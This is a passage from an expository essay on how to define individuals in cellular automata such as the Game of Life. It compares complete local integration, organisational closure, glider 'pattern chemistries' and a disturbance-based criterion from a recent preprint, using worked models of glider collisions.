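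On the other hand, repetition excludes much of what happens in a life. A row of four live cells in the Game of Life becomes a rectangle of six, and one step later a beehive, which is a still life:

```
t=0       t=1       t=2
......    ......    ......
......    ..##..    ..##..
.####.    ..##..    .#..#.
......    ..##..    ..##..
......    ......    ......
```

The first two shapes never return, so a criterion based on shape or closure identifies an individual only from the third onward. CLI could in principle cover the whole development, although nobody has calculated it for this case. A caterpillar that becomes a butterfly raises the same problem. A defender of closure could plausibly answer that the insect's metabolism keeps repeating while its shape changes, but would then have to say which processes define the individual.

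Biehl considers it an advantage that ι-entities need no such choice, since their later time slices may have no organisational similarity to the earlier ones. That seems right for a definition of entities in general. But if the aim is to find things that maintain themselves, closure adds a condition that CLI lacks, and it would make sense to apply closure to patterns that have already passed the CLI test. Biehl and colleagues said in 2016 that they hoped their measure would help formalise Beer's ideas, some of which still lacked formal expressions. Both approaches also require knowledge of the law. To find out which dead cells belong to a glider, Beer has to work out what would happen if they were alive, though he does not need to know how likely that is.

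### One boundary for every history

Biehl and colleagues object to averaged measures because such measures fix the same boundary for all trajectories. For example, suppose cell 1 holds a random value, and a switch that is equally likely to be on or off determines where that value goes. The value stays in cell 1 if the switch is off and moves to cell 2 if it is on, and the other cell receives a new random value. In any one history, the old value of cell 1 determines the later value of exactly one of the two cells.

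The average mutual information between the old value of cell 1 and each of the later cells is about 0.19 bits. Because an averaged measure gives the same value for both later cells, a search based on it would have to include both or neither in every history. If we calculate the averages separately for each position of the switch, the correct cell shares 1 bit with the old value and the other shares none.

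The objection is therefore correct about the formulas as Krakauer and colleagues wrote them. It matters less for their intended applications, such as the firing rates of neurons or the number of organisms in a population, where the same variables are meaningful throughout. One could also remove the averaging, because both ways of splitting the information hold for single cases too. A system would then be autonomous in some histories and not in others, as entities should be, but it would be a pattern (a set of variables with particular values) rather than just a set of variables.

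CLI also has this problem to some extent. Suppose the switch is off, the value 1 stays in cell 1, and cell 2 also receives a 1 by chance. The pattern "cell 1 was 1, cell 2 is now 1" has a CLI of 0.585 bits, the same as the corresponding pattern for cell 1. This is because a pattern has the same CLI in every history where it occurs, including those in which the value did move. If we add the state of the switch to both patterns, the one that follows the value has a CLI of 0.415 bits and the other has −0.585 bits, so only the first is an ι-entity. CLI can therefore give different boundaries in different histories, but only if the pattern includes whatever makes the histories differ.

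## Collisions, mergers and absorption

A glider that crosses an empty grid has only one candidate for its past, but a thing that comes out of a collision may have two. In a well-known collision in the Game of Life, the kickback reaction, two gliders meet and leave a single glider, which travels in the opposite direction to one of the originals. There are at least five possible verdicts on what happened:

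- The first glider survives, and the second is gone.
- The second glider survives, and the first is gone.
- Both gliders continue in the one that is left.
- All three are parts of a single merged thing.
- Both gliders have ended, and the one that is left is new.

These verdicts differ only in which time slices they assign to the same thing. They agree on the state of every cell at every step, so examining the grid more closely will not decide between them.

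Biehl uses collisions to argue against matching time slices. He says that most candidate definitions have difficulty when entities collide, appear or disappear. For example, the filters that highlight gliders don't determine whether both gliders lose their identity in a collision, or whether one survives and perhaps only changes direction. He adds that if gliders are ι-entities, CLI could show which of them survive, if any.

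Biehl and colleagues (2017) illustrate the problem with rule 62, a cellular automaton with a single row of cells, in which two gliders meet and a third leaves. They first mark the event as three separate patterns, then as a single long pattern that follows a glider as it absorbs another, keeps its identity and "grows". They drew these patterns by hand, and say that CLI could distinguish the two cases in principle but that they have not shown this for gliders.

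### A collision with three bits

A model small enough to calculate in full illustrates how CLI would apply when two things meet. The model does not come from the literature. Bits A and B record whether each thing is present before they meet. Each bit is 1 (present) with probability one half, independently of the other. Bit C records whether a thing is present afterwards, and there are four possible laws for it.

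Take the law that C is 1 if A or B is 1, and the history in which all three are 1. C is 1 in three of the four equally likely cases, and A guarantees it. For the pattern of A and C alone, the SLI is therefore

$$\log_2\frac{1/2}{1/2\times 3/4} = \log_2\frac{4}{3} = 0.415 \text{ bits}$$

The same holds for B and C. The pattern of all three has probability 1/4. If we separate A from B and C, each block has probability 1/2, so the SLI is zero and the triple is not an ι-entity.

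The table gives the results in bits for all four laws. For a pair, the SLI is also the CLI. For a triple, the CLI is the smallest of the last four values in the row.

| Law | History (A, B, C) | {A,C} | {B,C} | Triple, A cut off | Triple, B cut off | Triple, C cut off | Triple, all separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C copies A | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C = A or B | 1, 1, 1 | 0.415 | 0.415 | 0 | 0 | 0.415 | 0.415 |
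| C = A and B | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C = A xor B | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the first law, only {A,C} is an ι-entity, so A survives and has absorbed B. A close counterpart in the Game of Life is the eater, a still life of seven cells. A glider that hits it in the right place disappears, and the eater regains its shape within a few steps. An amoeba digesting a bacterium is similar if the amoeba would have survived without it.

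Under the "or" law, {A,C} and {B,C} are both ι-entities but the triple is not, so A and B both continue in C without forming a larger whole. Two drops of water that run together behave this way if either drop alone would also have left a drop there. People have built logic gates in the Game of Life in which a glider stands for 1 and its absence for 0, and the glider that comes out of an "or" gate could likewise have come from either input.

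Under the "and" law, all three patterns have a CLI of 1 bit. The survivor continues both A and B and is part of a merged entity. The kickback reaction resembles this law, since neither glider alone would have put a glider on the survivor's path. Among living things, a lichen forms only if a fungus meets a suitable alga. The bacteria that became mitochondria are a similar case, because their host cells came to depend on them.

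Under the "xor" law, C is 1 if exactly one of A and B is 1. If both are present, they annihilate each other, so the history in the table starts with only one thing. A and B carry information about C only jointly, so the only ι-entity is the triple, which includes the absence of B. An example would be an animal that lives only because its rival never arrived. Reversing the law, so that C is 1 if A and B are equal, gives the same values for a real merger, with both things present, but then a thing also appears when neither was there.

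This last case does not carry over exactly to gliders. In the model, "B is absent" is a single value, but on a grid many arrangements of cells count as the absence of a glider, and a pattern would have to specify one of them, such as an empty square.

### How common the two things are

Biehl and colleagues noted in 2016 that a part which often occurs without the rest lowers the evidence for integration. The verdicts on a collision should therefore depend on how common the colliding things are. If A and B are each present with probability one tenth, the CLI values in bits become:

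| Law | {A,C} | {B,C} | Triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| C copies A | 3.32 | 0 | 0 |
| C = A or B | 2.40 | 2.40 | 0 |
| C = A and B | 3.32 | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| C = A xor B | 2.32 | −0.85 | 0.15 |

Under the first three laws, the verdicts are the same as before, but the numbers are larger. Under the "xor" law, {A,C} now scores about fifteen times as high as the triple. B is absent in nine cases out of ten, so A's presence is almost enough to predict C. The natural verdict is now that A survived, although the law and the history have not changed.

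The ranking can also change under the "and" law if A and B are not equally common. The CLI of {A,C} is $-\log_2$ of A's probability, and the CLI of {B,C} is $-\log_2$ of B's. If A is present half the time and B one time in eight, {A,C} and the triple have 1 bit and {B,C} has 3 bits. If we swap the two frequencies, {A,C} has 3 bits, and {B,C} and the triple have 1 bit.

This measure therefore always links the survivor more closely to the rarer partner. A fire needs both oxygen and a spark, but the measure would link it more closely to the spark because oxygen is nearly always present. People may talk about causes this way, but rarity is a poor reason for deciding which of two patterns survived. Both were equally necessary, and how often each appears in other histories doesn't change what happened in this one.

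Under the "or" law, by contrast, {A,C} and {B,C} tie at every combination of frequencies. Either A or B alone guarantees the survivor, C, so each raises C's probability to 1 from the same starting value.

### From a meal to a merger

Absorption and merger look like different kinds of event, but in this model they are the two ends of a scale. Suppose C can be 1 only if A is. If B was present too, A certainly survives. If B was absent, A survives with probability $s$. With A and B again present half the time each, {A,C} has a CLI of 1 bit whatever $s$ is, while for the triple

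$$\iota = \log_2\frac{2}{1+s}$$

If $s$ is 1, A didn't need B, so the triple scores zero and the case reduces to the first law. If $s$ is 0, A could not have survived without B, so the triple scores 1 bit and the case reduces to the "and" law. If absorbing B raises A's chance of survival from 90 to 100 per cent, the triple scores 0.074 bits.

The scale measures how much the survivor needed the other thing, not how much of the other thing is left. If an amoeba is about to starve and digests the last available bacterium, the scale therefore counts this as a merger, but if the amoeba is well fed, digesting the same bacterium counts as absorption. Most people would say that the same thing happened to the bacterium in both cases.

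The model needs another bit to represent what is left of B. Let C copy A again, and let T record whether the survivor contains a trace of B, which it does only if A and B were both present. The pattern of all four bits has a CLI of 1 bit, as high as that of {A,C}. So even if B made no difference to A's survival, a reliable trace of B is enough to make B part of an entity with A. The trace could be a living symbiont that the host keeps or a harmless stain. CLI does not distinguish them because it depends only on probabilities.

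A pattern absorbed by another may not disappear completely, because it can leave traces. In the Game of Life, an eater absorbs a glider without leaving a trace of it, which is possible because different states can have the same successor. Under a reversible law, where every state has exactly one predecessor, the whole later state always determines whether there was a glider, although the evidence may be spread over many cells.

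A defender of CLI can answer that most traces are unreliable and therefore count for little. If the stain also appears in 90 per cent of the A's that never met B, the CLI of the four-bit pattern falls to 0.074 bits, while {A,C} still has 1 bit. We could then say that A survived and B contributed slightly, which makes the answer a matter of degree, as with the arm and the rock.

### When the survivor counts as new

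It is hardest to use CLI to conclude that both things ended and a new one began. If A and B are independent and together make C more probable, C must form an ι-entity with A, with B or with both. For example, if {A,B,C} fails only because separating B from A and C gives a value of zero or less, then A alone must raise the probability of C at least as much as A and B do together, so {A,C} passes. Every product of such a collision therefore forms an ι-entity with at least one of the things that collided, and the sign of the CLI can never show that the product is entirely new.

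The size of the CLI can suggest it, however, once the survivor has lasted a little longer. Let D be a bit one step later that copies C. Under the "and" law, with A and B present half the time each, C and D are 1 only in a quarter of all cases. The CLI of {C,D} is therefore

$$\log_2\frac{1/4}{1/4\times 1/4} = 2 \text{ bits}$$

No pattern that includes A or B can have a CLI above 1 bit, because separating a single bit that equals 1 half the time from the rest of the pattern never gives more than that. The survivor is therefore more strongly tied to its own future than to either of the things that produced it. If we choose the pattern with the highest CLI, a new individual begins at the collision.

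Under the first law, {C,D} and {A,C,D} each have 1 bit, so nothing suggests a new beginning. This fits the intuition that an eater is still the same after a meal, while a lichen is not just the fungus that was there before. But under the "and" law, {C,D} scores higher only because C is rarer than A or B, and the intuition about the lichen does not depend on rarity.

### Accepting overlap or excluding it

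CLI alone allows several answers for the same collision. Under the "and" law, the survivor is part of {A,C}, {B,C} and the triple, and the definition provides no way to choose one of them as the real survivor. One could accept this, as with the cup and the truncated cup, and it may be literally true of some collisions that A and B both continue in C. Entities of different sizes also commonly overlap, as an animal and its cells do. But the counting problem returns, because {A,C} and {B,C} would be two things where everyone sees one glider.

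The alternative, which the wider theory allows, is to add a rule that excludes some ι-entities. In *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, Biehl and Polani (2017) treat the entity set as a largely independent choice, which could be based on CLI, organisational closure or some other condition. Biehl considers several such rules in his thesis, though not for collisions.

The simplest rule for overlapping entities is what Biehl calls general non-interpenetration, under which two different entities that share a cell at some time can never occur in the same history. This seems right for solid objects, but Biehl points out that it conflicts with counting both an organism and its biological cells as entities. It also forbids overlap without determining which of the overlapping patterns to exclude.

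Biehl also defines a weaker rule, which is enough for his account of perception. It forbids two entities from occurring in the same history only if they are identical up to some time and differ later. He compares such a pair to two light beams that fall on the same spot on a wall and then move apart. Cell division doesn't break the rule if we treat the dividing cell as one entity that ends up in two places. A merger is like two beams that start apart and come together. The rule allows this because {A,C} and {B,C} have different pasts, so it would not rule out any of the verdicts on a collision.

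A third possibility is to forbid overlap only between entities on the same scale, such as patterns of the same size. This would allow cells within an organism. In the three-bit model, it would forbid keeping both {A,C} and {B,C}, but give no reason to prefer either.

### Using the best division of the whole history

The most developed suggestion relies on a theorem about complete histories, the disintegration theorem, which Biehl and colleagues (2017) consider their main result. We calculate the SLI of a complete history for every partition, including the undivided one, whose SLI is zero. We then discard every partition that we could divide further without raising the SLI. By the theorem, every block in the remaining partitions is an ι-entity or a single cell, and every ι-entity in the history is a block in at least one of these partitions.

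Blocks of the same partition never overlap, so Biehl suggests keeping only the remaining partition with the lowest SLI for each history. This partition gives the history the shortest codeword achievable by encoding blocks separately, and it uses as many blocks as possible without making the codeword longer.

We can compare this with the rule of choosing the highest CLI and, among ties, the largest pattern. For the model with A, B, C and D, and with A and B present half the time each, the two rules give these verdicts:

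| Law | Highest CLI, then largest | Partition with the lowest SLI |
|---|---|---|
| C copies A | A survives | A survives |
| C = A or B | tie between A and B | tie |
| C = A and B | a new thing begins | merger |
| C = A xor B | merger | merger |

Both rules handle absorption well, but neither resolves the "or" case, where four partitions tie for the lowest SLI. One assigns the survivor to A, another assigns it to B, and the other two divide it between them, so that it is A at the first step after the collision and B at the next, or the reverse. Biehl and colleagues found in their own small systems that several of the remaining partitions can have the same SLI, so the rule doesn't guarantee a set of entities without overlap unless something else breaks the ties.

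The rule also favours large entities, because the undivided history always has an SLI of zero. The rule separates two things only if doing so gives an SLI of zero or less, and even a very weak connection can prevent this. In the noisy two-cell system, if neither cell changes over three steps, the division into two rows has an SLI of about 0.029 bits and every other division has a higher SLI, so the rule leaves the history undivided. In a large system with weak connections throughout, some histories would contain only one entity, the entire history.

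Under the partition rule, unlike under CLI alone, the same pattern can be an entity in one history and not in another. Under the "or" law, {A,C} has a CLI of 0.415 bits whether or not B was there, but under the partition rule A survives if B was absent, and the result is a tie if B was present. This is closer to how people think about survival, since whether a glider is still the same glider may depend on what it ran into. But whether a pattern is an entity then depends on the entire history around it as well as on the pattern itself.

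## Identity by the simplest account of each step

Biehl argued against matching time slices in his thesis, but he and Nathaniel Virgo return to the approach in *Towards chemistries in dynamical systems* with a new way to decide which match is right. They treat the patterns on the grid as molecules and the changes during one update as reactions. A glider moving counts as one reaction, while one glider vanishing and another appearing counts as two. They propose describing each update with as few reactions as possible and checking whether there is only one way to do so.

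### Multisets and Petri nets

A chemist can describe the contents of a flask by the number of molecules of each kind. The mathematical term for such a list is a multiset, which gives every kind a whole number, possibly zero. Two gliders in a shape called the rocket and one in a shape called the wedge make the multiset

$$2\,|\text{rocket}\rangle + |\text{wedge}\rangle$$

A Petri net, which chemists call a chemical reaction network, adds the possible reactions. It has a set of kinds and a set of transitions, each of which consumes one multiset of kinds and produces another. Burning hydrogen, for example, is a transition that consumes two hydrogen molecules and one oxygen molecule and produces two water molecules. Each item a transition consumes or produces is a token.

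The transitions that occur together in one update also form a multiset, which we can call an account of the update. Biehl and Virgo require an account to consume every token present before the update and produce every token present after it, so even a glider that carries on needs a transition. In an ordinary Petri net, some tokens can remain untouched.

### Three choices and one condition

To describe a system in this way, an observer makes three choices:

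1. the frames of reference, which are the places and orientations from which to look for patterns;
2. the pattern shapes to look for in each frame;
3. the transitions that tokens may undergo, where a token is a shape found in a particular frame.

Let $x$ be the state of the system, $h(x)$ the next state, and $\varphi(x)$ the multiset of all tokens in $x$. The observer also needs a function $\theta$ that picks an account for each state. The result is a pattern chemistry if, for every state,

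$$\varphi(x) = \mathrm{src}(\theta(x)) \quad\text{and}\quad \varphi(h(x)) = \mathrm{tgt}(\theta(x))$$

where src is everything the account consumes and tgt everything it produces. In other words, the transitions must turn the tokens present now into the tokens found after the update.

Many accounts may satisfy this condition. A pattern chemistry is unambiguous if, for every state, $\theta(x)$ uses fewer transitions than any other account that satisfies the condition. A tie for the fewest in even one state makes the chemistry ambiguous.

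The frames are necessary because we can't read "the state of the glider" off the grid with a single function. Biehl's *Gliders and similar phenomena in (categorical) systems theory* gives the example of a grid with two gliders, where in seventeen steps the first will have the shape and position that the second has now. The grid therefore contains two stages of what looks like one glider's life at the same time. With a separate function for each frame, both gliders are tokens, and the transitions determine which earlier token each one continues.

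### The glider's chemistry

The glider's sixteen configurations are all rotations and reflections of two shapes:

```
wedge    rocket
.#.      #.#
..#      .##
###      .#.
```

Biehl and Virgo therefore use only two pattern shapes and put the differences of position, direction and handedness into the frames of reference. Beer considered the same choice in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014). He wrote that two is arguably the right number of states from the glider's own point of view, because a glider cannot determine its orientation.

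The simplest transitions are creation, which produces a token from nothing, and annihilation, which consumes a token and produces nothing. With these alone, every update has exactly one account, in which all the old gliders vanish and all the new ones appear. No new glider is therefore ever the continuation of an old one.

To make the connection, Biehl and Virgo add movement transitions based on Beer's rule that a glider's successor must lie entirely within its light cone. One step ahead, the light cone contains the glider's own 22 cells and the 24 cells around them. A glider may move to any glider configuration that fits inside these 46 cells, whatever its direction.

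If there are $m$ gliders before an update and $n$ after it, and $k$ of them move, the account uses

$$m + n - k$$

transitions, since each movement replaces one annihilation and one creation. The shortest account is therefore the one with the most movements, and creation and annihilation are left for gliders that have no partner.

### Why there is only one shortest account

An account could be ambiguous if one glider had two possible successors, or if two gliders had the same possible successor. Biehl and Virgo rule out both cases because two gliders cannot fit into the light cone of one, which they say is easy to see by trying.

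Working through the overlaps by hand confirms it, although the margin is small. The light cone is a seven-by-seven square with three cells missing. Two gliders can share such a square only if they sit corner to corner, as these two wedges do:

```
.......
.###...
.#.....
..#.#..
.....#.
...###.
.......
```

The two gliders and their dead margins cover two opposite corners of the square. The light cone lacks two corners on the same side, so it always excludes one of those the gliders cover. A similar argument shows that two gliders can never have a common successor. If the light cone were the full square, the pair would fit, and uniqueness would depend on whether a single glider can ever turn into that pair.

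Gliders can nevertheless multiply. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* gives an example in which a glider, disturbed by its surroundings, produces a second one whose margin at first overlaps its own. At most one of them can lie in the parent's light cone, so under the rule only one can count as the original and the other must be new.

For patterns other than gliders, overlapping light cones need not cause a tie. Suppose A could become C or D, but B could become only D. The shortest account is then that A became C and B became D, because any other account has fewer movements. So the rule can settle some cases that the light cone alone leaves open, though what happened to A depends on what B could have done.

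### What Beer's rule counts as one life

The rule allows a glider to change a great deal. Beer tried all $2^{24}$ arrangements of the cells around a glider and found that 99.57 per cent destroy a wedge at the next step and 99.87 per cent destroy a rocket. A wedge survives in 72,440 arrangements and reverses direction in 43,008 of these, or 59 per cent. Under the rule it is still the same glider, though an observer might well think that one glider had gone and another had come back. If the rest of the grid is empty, only 2,241 of the 72,440 survivors still exist after ten steps.

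In *Bittorio revisited*, Beer (2019) extended this to whole lives. For small enough grids, he derived every life a glider can have, given how the glider and its environment constrain each other.

The same rule underlies Beer's statistics of gliders on random grids of 100 by 100 cells. If each cell starts alive with probability $p$, the expected number of gliders per cell is

$$16\,p^5(1-p)^{17}$$

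because there are sixteen configurations, each with five live and seventeen dead cells. This is highest when $p$ is 5/22, or about 0.23, which gives about 1.2 gliders on the whole grid. Almost all of these are destroyed in the first update, and almost all the gliders at the next step are new. For starting densities between 0.2 and 0.6, the number of gliders rises until about step 60 and then falls slowly over thousands of steps. Creation and destruction nearly balance for most of this time, so very small differences between them decide whether gliders become more or less common.

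Each glider at a given step has either persisted or just been created, and the light-cone rule determines which. A stricter rule would count some of the persisting gliders as one destruction and one creation each. Both rules would give the same number of gliders at each step, so changes in that number are not evidence for the light-cone rule over another.

### Collisions

Suppose gliders A and B are on the grid before an update and only one glider, C, is there afterwards. The shortest account depends on where C lies:

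| Position of C | Shortest account | Transitions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| in A's light cone only | A moves to C, B is annihilated | 2 | A survives |
| in neither light cone | A and B are annihilated, C is created | 3 | C is new |
| in both light cones | either A or B moves to C | 2 | tie |

The case in the last row cannot occur with gliders, so the rule gives a definite answer for every collision between them. One possible answer is that the survivor is entirely new, which the sign of CLI alone can never show.

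Many collisions take several steps and leave no glider on the grid for part of that time. Both original gliders have then been destroyed, and any glider that emerges from the debris is new, even if it appears in the right place and continues in the same direction. Beer found that two gliders alone on a grid cannot turn each other directly, because while both exist, each moves as if the other were absent. He also examined techniques that enthusiasts use to redirect gliders, and all of them destroyed the original and made another several steps later. The glider that emerges from a kickback reaction is therefore probably new, though only a step-by-step check of the reaction could confirm this.

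Whether an individual persists under this rule can also depend on which shapes the observer has listed. An eater loses its shape for a few steps when it absorbs a glider. If the only listed shapes are the glider and the intact eater, the rule implies that the eater was destroyed and a new one replaced it. If the observer adds the damaged shapes and allows suitable transitions between them, the same eater can persist throughout.

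### Two chemistries that fail

Live cells are a natural choice of token, but their movements can be ambiguous. When a blinker flips, each of its three old cells has all three new cells in its light cone, so there are $3! = 6$ ways to match old cells to new ones, each with three movements. The rule gives no basis for choosing among the six matchings.

One restriction is to let a live cell persist only in its own place. The blinker then has one shortest account, in which the centre cell persists, two cells are annihilated and two are created. One could instead allow movement in a single direction only, but this is less natural, and Biehl and Virgo object that it is like shifting the entire grid.

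The second failure comes from counting the rockets and wedges on the whole grid without recording where they are. Suppose there is one rocket and one wedge before the update, and one of each after it. Either both gliders changed shape or both kept their shape, and each account uses two transitions. We could tell which happened from the actual grid, but not from the counts.

If a glider were forbidden to keep its shape, this tie would disappear, but the account would still not tell us which glider is which. If two rockets became two wedges, the only account would be that a rocket became a wedge twice, because a multiset records how many tokens changed but not which became which. A unique account therefore establishes identity only if the frames are fine enough to distinguish the tokens.

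### Why a glider looks like one moving thing

Biehl and Virgo also conjecture that observers see a glider as a moving object because its movement transitions are unambiguous. They extend this to other patterns and to transitions such as merging and replication, and call the conjecture speculative. As evidence, they note that people discussing the Game of Life often say that a live cell persists but rarely that it moves, and that treating the cell as persisting in place avoids ambiguity.

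This is suggestive, but it is one observation about language, and nobody seems to have tested the conjecture on observers. The stronger claim that ambiguity prevents us from seeing movement also has counterexamples. In a dense swarm of identical insects, we may be unable to tell which insect is which from one glance to the next, but we still see that they are moving. The conjecture is more plausible as an explanation of why we see the same glider throughout than of why we see movement at all.

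Uniqueness is also too easy to obtain. The chemistry with only creation and annihilation gives unique accounts, and so does one in which a single transition turns all the tokens on the grid into all the tokens at the next step. This second chemistry needs at most one transition per update, fewer than the glider chemistry usually needs. Biehl and Virgo reject it because it treats every combination of tokens as an indivisible whole. Their reason is good, but it does not follow from the fewest-transitions rule, which applies to accounts only after someone has chosen the transitions.

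The same problem arises on a smaller scale with mergers. In the table above, the account in which A survives uses two transitions. If we also allow a transition that consumes A and B and produces C, the merger account uses only one, so the rule selects it even if B made no difference to C. Biehl and Virgo suggest starting with creation and annihilation and adding other transitions as long as they cause no ambiguity. This test would not exclude the merger, because there is only one account with a single transition.

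### Comparison with complete local integration

Unlike CLI, the chemistry needs no probabilities and therefore no starting distribution. For gliders, we only have to compare two successive grids and check which gliders lie in which light cones. The chemistry also works in a deterministic system that always starts from the same state, where no pattern counts as an entity under CLI.

With the chemistry, however, the observer has to know what to look for. CLI can in principle be applied to any pattern, including one that nobody has noticed before, while the chemistry starts from a list of shapes and provides no way to judge whether a shape, such as half a glider, should be on it. Biehl and Virgo hope to find out eventually under what conditions a kind of pattern is worth considering, and think the absence of ambiguity may be part of the answer. The two approaches could also be combined, using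 the chemistry to trace a glider from step to step and CLI to test whether the resulting spatiotemporal pattern is integrated.

### Limits of the proposal

The definitions cover only finite systems, because a multiset can contain only finitely many tokens and an infinite grid can contain infinitely many gliders. Biehl and Virgo suggest that one might patch finite systems together, and say that the main difficulties already arise in the finite case.

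The choice of frames affects how many tokens and shapes a pattern has. A two-by-two block looks the same in all eight orientations, so with the frames used for gliders, a single block produces eight tokens. Using one frame per position would prevent this, but the glider would then have sixteen shapes instead of two. This leaves open how to track both patterns at once.

The argument for uniqueness is also specific to gliders. If a pattern divides into two and both halves lie in its light cone, either half could be the original, and the shortest accounts of the two possibilities are equally short. An observer can break the tie by allowing a transition from one parent to two offspring, which covers the division in a single step. But the parent then continues in neither half more than the other, so the observer's decision to allow that transition determines what happened to the parent.

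## Identity by where disturbances travel

If a pattern divides into two exact copies, any calculation on their contents gives the same result for both, so a criterion based on contents cannot show that there are two things. The glider chemistry distinguishes the copies by position. In a preprint dated 24 November 2026, Doubrovinski distinguishes them by cause and effect. Changing a cell in one copy affects that copy's later history but need not affect the other.

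The preprint is new and seems to have no reviews or replies yet. Doubrovinski proposed several of the main ideas and directed the revisions, but says that an AI system, Claude Opus 5.5, formulated the definitions, proved the results, ran the computations and wrote the text. The proofs therefore need independent checking. The proofs for the pairs of laws and the four fronts described below are short enough to check by hand, and they hold.

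### Transmission, separation and lineages

The definitions use Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given string. A short program can produce a million zeros, but the results of a million coin tosses almost always need a program about as long as the list itself. $K(x \mid y)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $x$ given $y$ as input. Changing the programming language changes these lengths by at most a constant. Kolmogorov complexity is defined for a single object, without a probability distribution over alternatives.

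To test a window, which is a finite set of cells at one time, we replace its contents with some arrangement $\delta$, leave the rest of the grid alone and let the law run. Let $v^\delta$ be the resulting contents of a later window, and let $z$ stand for everything else we know: the law, the earlier window, both times, and the state outside the earlier window when we disturb it. The earlier window transmits to the later one at level $k$ if a program of at most $k$ bits can find the later window from $z$, and if for at least three quarters of all arrangements

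$$K(\delta \mid z, v^\delta) \le k$$

The earlier window is separated from the later one if for at least three quarters of all arrangements

$$K(\delta \mid z) + K(v^\delta \mid z) - K(\delta, v^\delta \mid z) \le k$$

The left side is the information that $\delta$ and $v^\delta$ share. Transmission therefore means that we can infer nearly everything about the disturbance from the later window, and separation means that we can infer almost nothing.

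No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, but here we can mostly replace it with a count of the arrangements that lead to the same later contents. If there are 32, we need about 5 more bits to specify which one occurred.

A lineage is a sequence of windows, one for each time step, that meets two conditions. The contents of successive windows must determine each other up to $k$ bits, and each window must transmit disturbances to all later ones. Because the first condition compares only successive windows, the contents can change completely over many steps. This condition is very weak for simple objects. Even an empty window drifting through empty space satisfies it, and only the second condition rules that window out.

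Two lineages belong to the same individual at a given time if one transmits to the other then or later, either directly or through other lineages. The genealogy of the individuals is a graph of them over time. It contains a fission where one individual leads to two and a fusion where two lead to one.

### Information flow

The test with disturbances goes back to Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, which appeared in a journal in 2008. They compare it to tracking the water in a river by adding a dye that does not normally occur there. Their measure of the information flow from $A$ to $B$ is

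$$I(A \to B) = \sum_a p(a) \sum_b p(b \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) \log_2 \frac{p(b \mid \mathrm{do}(a))}{\sum_{a'} p(a')\, p(b \mid \mathrm{do}(a'))}$$

where $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that someone sets $A$ to the value $a$. If we only observed $A$ instead of setting it, this would be ordinary mutual information. The difference matters when two variables have a common source. If $X$ and $Y$ both copy the same random bit, they share 1 bit, but setting $X$ does nothing to $Y$, so the flow is zero.

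Ay and Polani also describe two bits that start with different values and both flip at every step. The bits may be copying each other, or each may be inverting itself. Both mechanisms produce the same recording, but the flow between the bits is 1 bit per step if they copy each other and zero if they invert themselves.

Doubrovinski accepts that transmission and separation are, up to constants, single-case versions of this flow, with every disturbance equally likely and the rest of the grid fixed. The parts the preprint claims as new include the condition on successive contents, the limit on the length of the program that finds the later window, and the genealogy.

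### Two laws with the same history

Observation is not enough, as Doubrovinski illustrates with two laws for a row of cells that each hold an upper and a lower bit. The static law changes nothing, while the shifting law keeps the upper bits in place and moves the lower bits one cell to the right at each step. The row starts with two exact copies of a pattern of $q$ upper bits, $L$ cells apart, and with every lower bit at zero. Shifting a row of zeros has no effect, so both laws produce the same history, in which the two copies never change.

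If we replace the contents of the left copy, including its lower bits, the right copy never changes under the static law. Under the shifting law, the new lower bits reach the right copy after $L$ steps and carry roughly $q$ bits of information. A criterion that uses only the history, such as the definition of a glider by its returning shape, must give the same result for both systems.

CLI is not open to this objection, because its probabilities depend on the law. Suppose $q$ is 1 and all starting states are equally likely. Take the pattern that consists of the left cell at time 0 and the right cell at time $L$. Each cell holds two bits, so each part of the pattern has probability 1/4. Under the static law the parts are independent, and the CLI is zero. Under the shifting law the later lower bit is a copy of the earlier one, so the whole pattern has probability 1/8, and its CLI is

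$$\log_2\frac{1/8}{1/4 \times 1/4} = 1 \text{ bit}$$

CLI detects the difference only because the lower bits vary across starting states, and this variation serves the same purpose as interventions do in this approach. If every lower bit always started at zero, CLI would be zero under both laws, but a disturbance would still reveal the difference.

The shifting law also shows that, for large $q$ and small $k$, neither transmission nor separation holds, because the right copy reveals only the lower half of the disturbance. The genealogy joins lineages only by transmission, so two lineages that pass half of every disturbance to each other would still count as two individuals.

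Knowing which regions affect which is not enough either, because two laws can match in this respect but preserve different amounts of information. Suppose each cell holds $m$ bits. One law moves them intact to the next cell. Another reduces them to a single bit, which records whether an odd number of them were 1, and moves that bit to the next cell. From a suitable starting state, both laws produce the same history, and disturbances have effects in the same places. CLI also distinguishes these two laws. If all starting states are equally likely, the CLI of a moving cell over one step is $m$ bits under the first law and 1 bit under the second.

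### A rule that copies every pattern

The main theorem concerns the parity rule, which people usually attribute to Fredkin. A cell is alive at the next step if an odd number of its four side neighbours are alive now. Here is what happens to a pattern in a square of side 2:

```
t=0       t=1       t=2
......    ......    ..#...
......    ..#...    ..##..
..#...    .##...    #...#.
..##..    .#.##.    ##..##
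......    ..##..    ..#...
......    ......    ..##..
```

After two steps there are four exact copies. In two steps, a live cell's influence can take sixteen routes. Going right and then up leads to the same cell as going up and then right, so these two routes cancel. The four routes that return to the start also cancel, so only the four straight routes remain. By the same reasoning, four steps move the copies by four cells, eight steps by eight, and so on. For a square of side $q$, exact copies appear at every power of two that is at least $q$.

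At other times the copies are scrambled, but each still contains enough information to recover the original. After $s$ steps, one copy is $s$ cells east of the original. Influence travels at most one cell per step, so the copy's easternmost column can depend only on the easternmost column of the original, and is identical to it. The next column depends only on the two easternmost columns of the original, one of which we now know. We can therefore recover the whole original column by column, and the same method works for the copies in the other three directions.

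These four moving squares, the fronts, are lineages. From step $q$ onward they are also separated. A disturbance in one front spreads at one cell per step, but it never reaches the other fronts because they are already too far away and move off at the same speed. The original square has therefore become four individuals by step $q$.

This count holds over a wide range of $k$. If $k is about q^2$ or more, every window trivially transmits to every other, because $q^2$ bits are enough to write out any disturbance. If $k$ is below some small constant, even the fronts fail the test. Any value in between gives four individuals, so for a square of side 10 the split holds over a range of about 100 bits. Doubrovinski treats the length of this range as a degree of individuality, but it depends only on the size of the square. The theorem holds for any contents, so an empty square on an empty grid also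 splits into four individuals.

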